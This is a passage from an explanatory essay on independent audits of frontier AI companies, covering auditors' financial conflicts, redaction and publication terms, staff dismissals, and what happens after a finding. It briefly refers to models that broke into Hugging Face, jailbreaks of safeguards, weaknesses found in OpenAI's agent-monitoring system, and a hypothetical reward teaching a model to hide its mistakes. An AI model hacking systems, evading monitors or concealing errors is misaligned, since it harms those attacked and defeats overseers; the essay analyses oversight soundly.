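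The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addressed both sides of the condition. It restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audit, which reduced V. It also created the audit regulator mentioned earlier, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not include this requirement. Companies still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

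Inspections seem to improve audits. In a 2016 study in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that let the US regulator inspect them with those in countries that didn't. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The additional warnings could partly reflect extra caution, but Lamoreaux also found less manipulation of earnings among these auditors' clients.

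Credit ratings show more closely what happens when an assessor has more business to lose. Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency for a rating, which investors use to judge the risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. The agencies may use different methods, but that doesn't easily explain why the gap grows with the money involved.

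Griffin and Tang studied a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt securities judged the securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued ratings. The size of the difference between the two teams' assessments also predicted later downgrades. Separating assessors from the people who bring in business therefore seems worthwhile, even within one firm.

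In 2008, New York's attorney general agreed with the rating agencies that issuers would pay upfront. An agency could then give an unwelcome rating and still keep its fee, although the issuer could hire a different agency next time.

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, is close to auditee-pays. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because of the work's "importance and urgency". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find faults and testing their safeguards.

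Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture might have to publicise a problem with a product that thousands of its consultants recommend. Accenture could therefore lose this business, as well as the evaluation fee, if it displeased Anthropic.

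Accenture had also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the evaluation agreement is non-exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers' models. A firm with several large clients depends less on any one of them. But Accenture sells help with both companies' products, so bad news about either could hurt its sales. Its work with businesses may make it good at noticing how models fail in offices and factories, which is the expertise Anthropic says it wants.

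Anthropic's choice of Accenture looks awkward under its own criteria for independence. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may meet a strict reading of those criteria, but it could still have a reason to please Anthropic.

Anthropic accepts that direct payment isn't a good permanent system and says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. ANI traces this position to the policy framework Anthropic published in June. In the meantime, the company has also sought pilots with nonprofits that use their own money.

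### The open letter on independence

On September 18, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter saying that embedded evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP, the letter set three minimum conditions for the evaluating organisations: frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, they should have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies, and they should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings.

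The second condition is hard to reconcile with Accenture's role, as Tom's Guide also pointed out. A supporter of the deal could argue that a joint business group isn't "significant" for a firm of Accenture's size. That argument would be stronger if the companies published what the business was worth to each.

Under the three conditions, a company could still choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee. It could also decline to renew the contract after a harsh report, as long as nobody had promised renewal in return for a mild one. The auditor hoping for a $2 million renewal in the earlier example would meet all three conditions, so a company could satisfy them and still have a compliant auditor. The letter presents the conditions as a minimum, and its signatories may well want more.

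Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without saying what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules could bring it business. Her objection is still useful, especially her example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. Such a firm would have to criticise its own work to give a bad verdict.

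### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

Goodfire will help OpenAI debug training runs. If it later had to give a public verdict on those runs, it would be judging models it had helped to correct.

Goodfire also has unusual financial ties to companies it might audit. In the summer of 2026, a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or arranging some other commercial deal. The purchase price would have been over four times the $1.25 billion valuation Goodfire announced in February. These details come from The Information, as retold in IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Sam Altman joined the discussions while OpenAI was investigating incidents caused by its models. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

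Mowshowitz leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives for refusing OpenAI's offer. On a favourable view, its owners gave up a very large sum to stay independent. But independence was also their business plan, which depends on having AI developers as customers. OpenAI could make another offer, so the owners still have a possible reward to consider, though nobody has linked it to a finding.

Anthropic also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Its stake is small relative to Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation and is unlikely to give Anthropic much control. But a company partly owned by Anthropic will work inside Anthropic's main competitor, so a disclosure of Goodfire's interests would have to cover both companies.

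The Information reported that OpenAI has been in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a well-known security auditor, as summarised in Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*. Trail of Bits isn't one of OpenAI's four assessors, and OpenAI has good reason to buy security expertise after its serious security failures. But the field has few auditors, and each purchase would leave outsiders with fewer specialists to check OpenAI's work. The prospect of a sale could also influence an auditor long before anyone made an offer.

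### Why an unpaid auditor still depends on the company

METR says it accepts no compensation for its model evaluations or its reviews of companies' risk assessments, which avoids the most direct conflict of interest. According to AFP, it also takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. However, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to their models and free use of them, and METR also uses these models for research and engineering.

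Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's rule against taking company money doesn't fully answer this, since an investor in Anthropic could also gain or lose from METR's findings. But unlike Accenture, METR gives up the payment that would most obviously tie its income to a company's approval.

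METR also depends on Anthropic for access to its unreleased models, which donors can't supply and much of METR's work requires. The same incentive condition applies if V is the value of being invited back. An auditor that would give up $1 million of other funding to keep its access has as much reason to be lenient as one that expects a $1 million fee. An auditor might even soften one report for public-spirited reasons, so that it can still examine a more dangerous model later.

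The Hugging Face investigators described something close to this pressure when they admitted that worry about future invitations had affected some of their wording. They were unusually candid. If other auditors made similar compromises without disclosing them, readers couldn't tell from the reports.

METR's record gives some reason for optimism. OpenAI chose METR for the embedded programme even after METR's public complaint about o3 and its embarrassing report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Harsh reports therefore don't always end access, at least for a prominent organisation that a company would be embarrassed to exclude. Less prominent auditors have less protection, and the public wouldn't normally hear if a company stopped replying to one.

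Access can also work as a reward. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, and Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider expanding its access and publication rights after its current review. A trial period is a reasonable way to find out whether a new partner can keep secrets, but Anthropic will decide on the promotion after seeing what SecureBio wrote, which gives SecureBio an incentive to write favorably. Anthropic could remove that incentive by publishing the conditions for promotion beforehand and limiting them to matters such as security and accuracy.

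The companies have other ways to influence who examines them. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones. It is sensible to check that a person can be trusted with sensitive information, but without published criteria a company could also use approval to keep out its toughest critics. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and companies as a "lopsided power dynamic", and terms that differ from one auditor to the next make it more lopsided, because an auditor that insists on better terms knows the company can turn to another.

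One measure meant to stop secrets leaking to competitors could make this worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says that companies and evaluators have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, each could work with only one company at a time and would lose all its embedded work if it fell out with that company. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is better in this respect because it separates the embedded team from other METR staff, so METR can protect Anthropic's secrets while continuing to assess OpenAI.

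### Four ways to change the incentives

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for cooling-off periods between jobs in auditing and the industry, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Disclosure would be the easiest of these measures to introduce, and OpenAI has already said that companies and assessors should disclose conflicts, according to Reuters. But disclosure does not remove the conflict, and readers may not know how much to discount a report because of it.

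The other options differ in how much they reduce what the auditor gains by pleasing the company. The table compares some possible arrangements, again using invented figures. Each report has a 20% chance of being checked, and a check always finds a softened report.

| Arrangement | What leniency could earn the auditor | Penalty needed for honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company chooses and pays | $2 million | Over $10 million |
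| Company chooses, pooled fund pays the same fee | $2 million | Over $10 million |
| Company chooses an unpaid auditor that values access at $1 million | $1 million | Over $5 million |
| Random assignment, pooled fund pays | Nothing | Any penalty |
| Random assignment, but the auditor has other business with the company worth $8 million | $8 million | Over $40 million |

**Pooled funds.** A pooled fund does little by itself if the company still chooses the auditor, because the auditor still has to please the company to get the work. The fund would help nonprofits that refuse to take money directly from companies, and it could pay for audits of companies that don't want them. Contributions would have to be compulsory, or a company could leave after a damaging report. The companies also shouldn't control how the fund spends the money, or they could jointly cut off funding to an auditor they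 all disliked.

A flat fee doesn't reward a favourable verdict, but it lets an auditor make more money by doing less work. In Gujarat, the fee covered the cost of proper measurements, and random checks made it risky to skip them. A fund for AI audits would need similar checks and would have to pay extra when an auditor found something that needed more time.

**Random assignment** addresses the conflict more directly. Suppose four auditors are qualified to examine the hacking model and an outside body draws one at random each year. Each has a 25% chance of getting the next job, whatever it says about this one. But the field is small, and excluding auditors with commercial ties could leave very few to draw from. An embedded team may also need months to learn how a company works, so a new draw every year would waste much of what the last team had learned.

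A fixed term would reduce that waste. An outside body could draw an auditor for a single three-year term, which the company could end early only for a serious breach such as a leak. The auditor would have time to learn the company's systems and nothing to gain from pleasing it. The ban on early dismissal is essential because Gujarat's old rules also had a three-year limit, but plants could change auditors before it ran out. The company should also be able to object to a particular auditor for a stated reason, but someone else should decide whether the reason is good enough.

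**Cooling-off periods.** Even a randomly assigned auditor can hope for a job at the company they audit. A cooling-off period would make them wait, perhaps for two years, before taking one. Brundage and colleagues also want people who leave a company to wait before becoming auditors. That could exclude many qualified people from an already small field, because many of those who understand frontier training learned about it at the companies. A narrower rule could let them audit other companies immediately but keep them off their former employer's audits. Cooling-off rules should also cover acquisitions, since otherwise a company that can't hire its auditor's staff could buy the whole audit firm.

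**Appointment by government.** A government could choose the auditors or do the work itself. According to Stein and colleagues, auditors chosen by the company tend to be lenient because they want to be rehired, while auditors appointed by a public body have more reason to do good work because that body decides whether to reappoint them. But government contracting is slow and inflexible, which would be a serious problem when a company gives two weeks' notice of a release. An agency could avoid some of the delay by approving auditors and agreeing on their fees in advance.

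Stein and colleagues consider inflexibility less of a problem in industries with a few large companies, such as nuclear power, and frontier AI is similarly concentrated. However, they describe ideal types, and they note that in practice many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest because they also sell consulting. Accenture, for example, would still have its partnership with Anthropic if an agency appointed it as auditor.

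Governments also have their own interests, since they may use the models themselves or want their country's companies to stay ahead. A company that can no longer choose its auditor may try to influence the officials who do. An agency could make this harder by publishing how it selects auditors, which companies it has consulted, and why it replaced an auditor before their term ended.

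## What an auditor may publish

Preventing a company from choosing its auditor does little for the public if the company still controls the report. The company with the hacking model could accept an auditor drawn at random, hand over every transcript, and then delete the paragraph that puts the model above the threshold.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. Both companies also want to keep some information confidential, and most of the argument since then has been about how much of an auditor's report that confidentiality would cover.

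### Four reasons for secrecy

A frontier model's weights are worth stealing, and each outside organisation that holds secrets about them gives thieves another target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys (a password that lets software use a model) and had later probed its public-facing systems. The key was for public models only, and METR believes that neither incident exposed anything sensitive. Still, a nonprofit that attracts this kind of attention needs good security before it holds anything more valuable. No audit report needs to contain a model's weights, however. The risk of theft is a reason to control where auditors keep their material and how much they reveal about a company's defences, but not what they conclude.

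Misuse is a stronger reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how an auditor got past a model's safeguards would also show attackers how to do it. The need for secrecy is often temporary. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessments would give companies time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible if the delay has an end date. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days, since a maker with no deadline may never finish the repair. An auditor can also publish the result without the method. For example, the public learned that experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which helps people judge the safeguards while giving attackers almost no help.

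Companies also have trade secrets. Anthropic counts information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae, and Reuters reports that companies fear evaluators' staff could take such information to rivals. They have a fair claim to protection, and without it they would be unlikely to let auditors in. However, both companies may soon sell shares to the public at very high valuations, so bad news could also cost them money. An auditor can ask whether a passage would help a competitor build a better model. A description of a new training method would help, but a finding that the company's hacking exercises were too easy would only embarrass the company.

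The last reason is that a report could show rivals how to make faster progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, used this argument to defend the company's redactions in METR's report on how much AI was speeding up its research. He said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", ETV Bharat reported. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

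Unlike ordinary trade secrecy, McCandlish's argument appeals to the public interest, because faster progress everywhere would increase the danger METR was studying. But the redaction that protects the public from a faster race also protects Anthropic's lead in it, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the cut if the details had no commercial value. Competitors may also know some of the details already, since researchers move between companies. Someone who knew the field and could see the passage could probably judge whether they do, but readers of the redacted version can't.

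### When the secret is also the evidence

If the company with the hacking model argues that its staff pushed the model hard and the model still failed, readers would want to know how much computing power the staff used, what tools they gave the model and how they trained it for such tasks. Publishing these details could help a competitor. The auditor could instead write that the testing was "thorough", but without the details, readers can't judge that for themselves.

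Apollo Research will check OpenAI's claim that training did not reward subversion. The best evidence is the training code and the record of rewards, which OpenAI has good reason to keep from competitors. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit how much of the supporting evidence Apollo includes, according to UA.News. Apollo's verdict would still be worth more than OpenAI's own, even if some of the evidence were withheld. But readers would have to trust Apollo much as they previously had to trust OpenAI, so Apollo's skill and independence would matter even more.

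A company can also leave evidence out of a public report without redacting anything. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had no specific redactions to comment on. Yet the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave the public only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave the rest out. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) had seen unredacted material and commented on whether Anthropic's planned cuts were appropriate. A right to challenge redactions only helps with passages that a company wrote and then removed, not with evidence it summarised from the start.

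OpenAI's definitions suggest a reasonable minimum for publication. As Constantin describes them, a safety claim is a specific statement that evidence can test, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. These details don't usually explain how to build a model. A company could therefore agree to redact only evidence, never the claim, its assumptions or the auditor's verdict. Readers would then know what the verdict was about, even though they might be unable to check it.

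### The negotiations of October 2026

The contracts were still unsettled after the public promises of September. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose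 whether it had made major redactions.

Neither reply contradicts the main part of the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and a company can give up approval of a full text while keeping a broad right to remove passages. But the account of the private talks comes from unnamed people, and companies often open a negotiation by asking for more than they expect to get. The terms Anthropic announced for METR on October 15 were much better than the ones Reuters described.

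Reuters also saw a contract between an AI company and a firm that evaluates its models. Such contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information in their reports without the company's consent. These clauses are normal in the technology industry, where suppliers rarely have reason to publish what they learn about customers, but an auditor's job is to publish what it learns, or at least pass it on. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

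No outside rule would have helped the evaluators in these talks. The White House Accord leaves the details open. The researchers' open letter, which had more than 200 signatures by October, also asks for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation, but no company has to follow it.

### A private report and a public summary

A pilot at OpenAI had the strictest publication terms. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found weaknesses that the company had missed.

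OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose those redactions. They noted that some earlier evaluations had allowed such disclosure and said they expected more transparency in future.

Most of these terms are easy to defend, because the researchers were looking for vulnerabilities in a security system and a detailed public list of them could have helped attackers. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency about the system. The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to justify, because a reader learns almost nothing dangerous from being told that OpenAI removed a paragraph.

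An invented example shows how much this ban can harm readers. Suppose auditors write 100 reports, and 20 of them contain a seriously damaging finding. Companies redact that finding from ten reports and leave it in the other ten. They also redact a harmless trade secret from 30 of the other 80 reports, and the remaining 50 appear in full. A reader picks up one of the 90 reports that, as published, contain no damaging finding.

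- If auditors can't disclose redactions, all 90 look alike. Ten of them hide a damaging finding, so the chance is about 11%.
- If auditors can disclose redactions, the reader can put the 50 complete reports aside as safe. Among the 40 redacted ones, the chance is 25%.
- If auditors can also say whether a redaction affected their conclusions, and do so honestly, the reader can tell the ten from the 30.

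The companies keep the same secrets in all three cases. Disclosing redactions also restores some of the pressure that Grossman and Milgrom described, because readers who know that something is missing can treat silence as bad news. A company that wanted to avoid suspicion would then have a reason to redact less.

### How the terms compare

Later agreements all give auditors some right to talk about redactions, except in Anthropic's lowest tier, where the company must approve the whole report.

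| Arrangement | What the company can do to the report | What the auditor can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, with no veto | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |
| Anthropic's middle tier | Require redactions, with no power to approve the report | Can challenge the redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Approve the report before publication | No right announced |
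| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redactions of confidential information, including evidence | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Could not independently disclose redactions |

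The most important difference is in how the agreements define what a company can remove. Anthropic and METR fixed narrow categories beforehand, so Anthropic can't invent a new one after reading an unwelcome draft. By Transluce's account, its terms include "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded auditor learns, since the auditor is there to see what the public can't. Apollo's terms fall between these two. As Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but many unfavourable findings are also confidential.

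Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. OpenAI may have good reason to keep an unreleased product secret. But one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and Transluce couldn't publicly report a similar danger if it found one in such a model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still learn of the danger, because it will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

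The agreements are vaguer about timing. OpenAI will see Transluce's report before release, but Transluce's announcement sets no deadline for redaction requests. A month's delay would matter little for a study of how a company designs its tests, but could matter a great deal for a finding about a model that goes on sale next week. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and disclose limits on access and redactions, according to Reuters.

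SecureBio's terms are the weakest in Anthropic's programme. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for commenting on a new partner's drafts, because a team that doesn't yet know the company will make mistakes that the company can correct. A right to comment would be enough for that. A right of approval also lets Anthropic block a report that contains no mistakes. Auditors who are new to the company also have the least power to negotiate these terms.

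### Information from staff

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it (in effect, confirms it in writing) or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule matters most when an employee tells an auditor something that isn't in the files.

If an engineer tells Apollo that a faulty reward taught a model to hide its mistakes, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for getting statements about what assessors learn informally. Apollo could also search the training records for the fault, if its access covers the right run. If OpenAI declines to attest and Apollo finds no proof, Apollo must leave the engineer's information out of its report. It may still report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

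There is a good case for some rule of this kind. Engineers speculate, misremember and complain about colleagues, and a casual remark can look like an official admission once it appears in an audit report. But the rule lets OpenAI judge testimony against itself. When asked for an attestation, OpenAI also learns what somebody has said, and in a small team, managers may be able to guess who said it. Apollo could instead publish such information as an unconfirmed, anonymous staff account alongside OpenAI's response, as journalists routinely do. Readers could then give the account less weight than a document, which is better than never hearing of it.

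### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also have to believe that talking to an auditor is safe. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that an internal investigation found they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and that the matter included work with an outside organisation that evaluates models. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had all posted publicly about the dangers of AI in the preceding weeks.

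Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

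OpenAI disputes this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and calling the matter a breach of trust, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further detail about what the three had done.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an auditor can still send the auditor a file that company rules protect, sincerely believing the auditor needs it. Korbak had written in September that he was glad to be allowed to criticise much of what OpenAI did in public, which suggests that the company did not fire people for open criticism alone. Without knowing what the three shared and which rule it broke, outsiders can't say whether the dismissals were fair.

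Other employees know that OpenAI fired a man whose work included talking to METR, but they don't know where he crossed the line either. Their safest response is to tell auditors as little as possible. The three researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had already chilled OpenAI's culture of open disagreement. This could happen even if the dismissals were justified.

A written rule, such as Anthropic's guidance on what employees may share with METR's team, would give employees who follow it a defence. Companies could also allow private interviews of the kind METR has proposed, and promise not to fire anyone for an honest mistake in talking to an approved auditor. They could still punish deliberate leaks to competitors.

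### Protecting secrets without hiding findings

The simplest way to stop documents from leaking is to keep them on site. The auditor reads them on the company's computers, writes the report there, and takes away only text the company has cleared. All the embedded programmes use some version of this arrangement. In the OpenAI pilot, company staff accompanied the researchers, whose devices "never left the premises".

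Having auditors read files on site makes copying harder, but they still remember what they read. It also doesn't determine what they can publish, and in practice it strengthens the company's position because the auditors' draft is on the company's machine. Reuters reports that the parties have discussed having company employees watch embedded teams as they work. An observer might prevent a leak, but would also see which files the auditors opened and which staff they met, so the company would learn of an awkward line of inquiry almost as soon as it began.

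An auditor can write one full report and cut it down for each audience. If a model's hacking ability is above the threshold and the company's own tests missed this, the public version might state those two facts. The board's version would add which tests failed and why. A regulator's version would include the attack itself, so that government experts could repeat it.

Companies have used parts of this system. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public report but had no editorial control over that report. Transluce will add a version for a board committee. METR and Transluce describe no version for a regulator, so the fullest account stays within the company or its parent foundation.

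Each version of an audit report may become milder as its audience gets larger. A board might read that a safeguard "failed repeatedly", while the public reads that it "could be improved". To prevent this, the auditor could word the verdict identically in every version and cut only the supporting evidence.

An auditor can publish a statement of how much the company's redactions weakened the evidence for the audit's conclusion. The auditor first writes down their conclusion and how confident they are, based on all the evidence they saw. After the company has made its redactions, they reread the report as an outsider would and note what it still supports. The statement might read: "We are confident that the model is above the threshold. The evidence printed here shows only that this is likely."

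The Hugging Face investigators published a limited statement of this kind. They said that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, that OpenAI had also redacted non-public information, and that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR, Apollo and Transluce now have the right to make such statements about their embedded work. This right places little burden on a company and should be standard, but it is useful only if auditors are willing to complain.

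When the auditor considers a passage essential and the company considers it secret, a referee whom both sides trust could read it privately and decide whether to print, paraphrase or omit it. Judges similarly inspect disputed documents in private before ruling on whether one side must hand them over. The referee would need a deadline and a default outcome. For example, the passage would stay in unless the company justified a redaction within two weeks.

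The 2026 agreements don't appear to include an outside referee. Transluce can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, which makes it a better judge than the executives, but it belongs to the foundation's board and has its own reasons to avoid embarrassing OpenAI. At Anthropic, METR can criticise a redaction in public but can't get anyone to reverse it. A referee would be particularly useful for claims like McCandlish's, where the question is whether a detail would help competitors. Finding one could be difficult, since most of the people best able to answer work for the competitors.

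**Computing on data the auditor never sees.** In some cases the auditor needs an answer from the data but doesn't need the data. Suppose the company says that it used at least a certain amount of computing power to test the hacking model, but won't reveal the figure. The check could work as follows:

1. The company computes a cryptographic hash of its testing records and gives it to the auditor. A hash is a short string of characters derived from a file. Changing one digit in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches.
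2. The auditor writes a program that adds up the computing power and compares the total with the promised minimum. The company inspects the program to make sure that it reveals nothing else.
3. The program runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The chip issues a signed record of which program ran, and the program checks that the records match the hash.
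4. The auditor receives one word, yes or no, and can publish it.

The company can limit what it reveals by limiting the number of answers. A program that returns k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities. Ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024, far too few to reveal a training method in detail. However, a single answer could still confirm that a company uses a particular technique.

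The terms that Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators announced in autumn 2026 don't mention this kind of computation. The programmes let people see secrets, then restrict what those people do. Casper and colleagues' proposal for "de facto white-box access" would go partway towards the same goal, since auditors would run their analyses on a model they couldn't copy.

The method suits narrow questions that both sides can write down in advance. The hash proves that nobody changed the records after the company handed over the hash, but the records could have been false or incomplete from the start. A program also checks only what it was written to check, so no yes-or-no program would have shown the Hugging Face investigators that they had misunderstood "PHASEONE".

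## Who decides after the auditor has reported

An auditor could publish every word of a damning report, and the company could still release the model the next morning. Suppose the auditor of the hacking model finds that it is above the threshold, the company's executives disagree, and the launch is a week away. What happens next depends on how much authority the company has kept over its own verdict. The possibilities form a rough ladder:

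1. Advice. The auditor tells the executives, who can ignore the finding without anyone outside hearing of it.
2. Published dissent. The auditor can say publicly that the model is above the threshold. The executives can still release it, but customers, journalists and legislators will know.
3. A duty to comply or explain. The company must accept the finding or publish its reasons for rejecting it. Companies listed in the UK have followed a rule of this kind on corporate governance since the 1990s.
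4. A legal duty to undergo an audit. The company can't skip the audit or cancel it after a bad year.
5. A power to block. An outside body can forbid the release until the company fixes the problem.

The order is only rough because a law that requires an audit may still leave its result advisory. A company that must be audited every year could therefore have more freedom over its launch than one that has voluntarily agreed to comply with the auditor's findings or explain why it won't.

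### How much the last step matters

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose a model has a serious fault that the company has missed or played down. The auditor gets access to the evidence with probability 0.8. Given that access, the auditor detects the fault with probability 0.6, and having detected it, reports it honestly with probability 0.9. The finding reaches the public with probability 0.7, and once it has, someone with power over the model acts on it with probability 0.5. The chance that the audit leads to a fix or a delay is

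0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 15%

| Step made certain | Chance that the audit leads to action |
|---|---:|
| None | 15% |
| Honest reporting | 17% |
| Access | 19% |
| Publication | 22% |
| Detection | 25% |
| Action | 30% |

Perfect access, a major point of dispute between companies and auditors, adds only four points, while guaranteeing that companies act on findings doubles the total. This result depends on the figures chosen, because making a step certain divides the total by that step's old probability, so the least likely step always offers the biggest gain. Someone who thinks companies nearly always act on published findings would replace the 0.5 with 0.9, and better detection would then help far more than new legal powers. The GPT-5.5 case could support either view, since OpenAI acted on the UK institute's jailbreak but launched before the institute could check the fix.

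The example also assumes that nobody acts on an unpublished finding. If a regulator received every finding directly, the publication step would drop out and the total would rise to about 22%, or 43% if the regulator always acted.

A change in one step can weaken another. A company with more to lose from a bad report has more reason to pressure its auditor. If a new blocking power raised the chance of action to 90% but cut the chance of honest reporting to 60%, the overall chance would be 18%, rather than the 27% expected if auditors' honesty did not change. A government that adds a blocking power should therefore also look at who chooses the auditor.

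The calculation leaves out faults that companies fix early because they expect an audit. It also leaves out harmless models that an auditor would delay by mistake, and these mistakes do more harm when the auditor's verdict is more binding.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

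Under the Accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This leaves the company to decide what it intended. If the company with the hacking model had built its filter for a much weaker model, the filter could work as designed and still let dangerous requests through. An auditor who kept to the Accord's wording could pass it.

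A bad finding goes to the board committee, which has to ensure the company fixes the problem. This is somewhat stronger than advice to executives, since directors may care less about a particular launch date. But the Accord doesn't require anyone to tell the public or the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Desai points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. In her account of a disputed finding, the developer still decides whether it calls for more tests, a fix or limits on release.

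The Accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The Accord was still voluntary in early December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The embedded programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI go a little further, since most of the auditors can publish a dissent within the limits of their contracts. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, which will see Transluce's findings, could delay a release. A bad finding could therefore in principle stop a launch without any law requiring it, though the decision would still rest with OpenAI's own committee.

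### State laws

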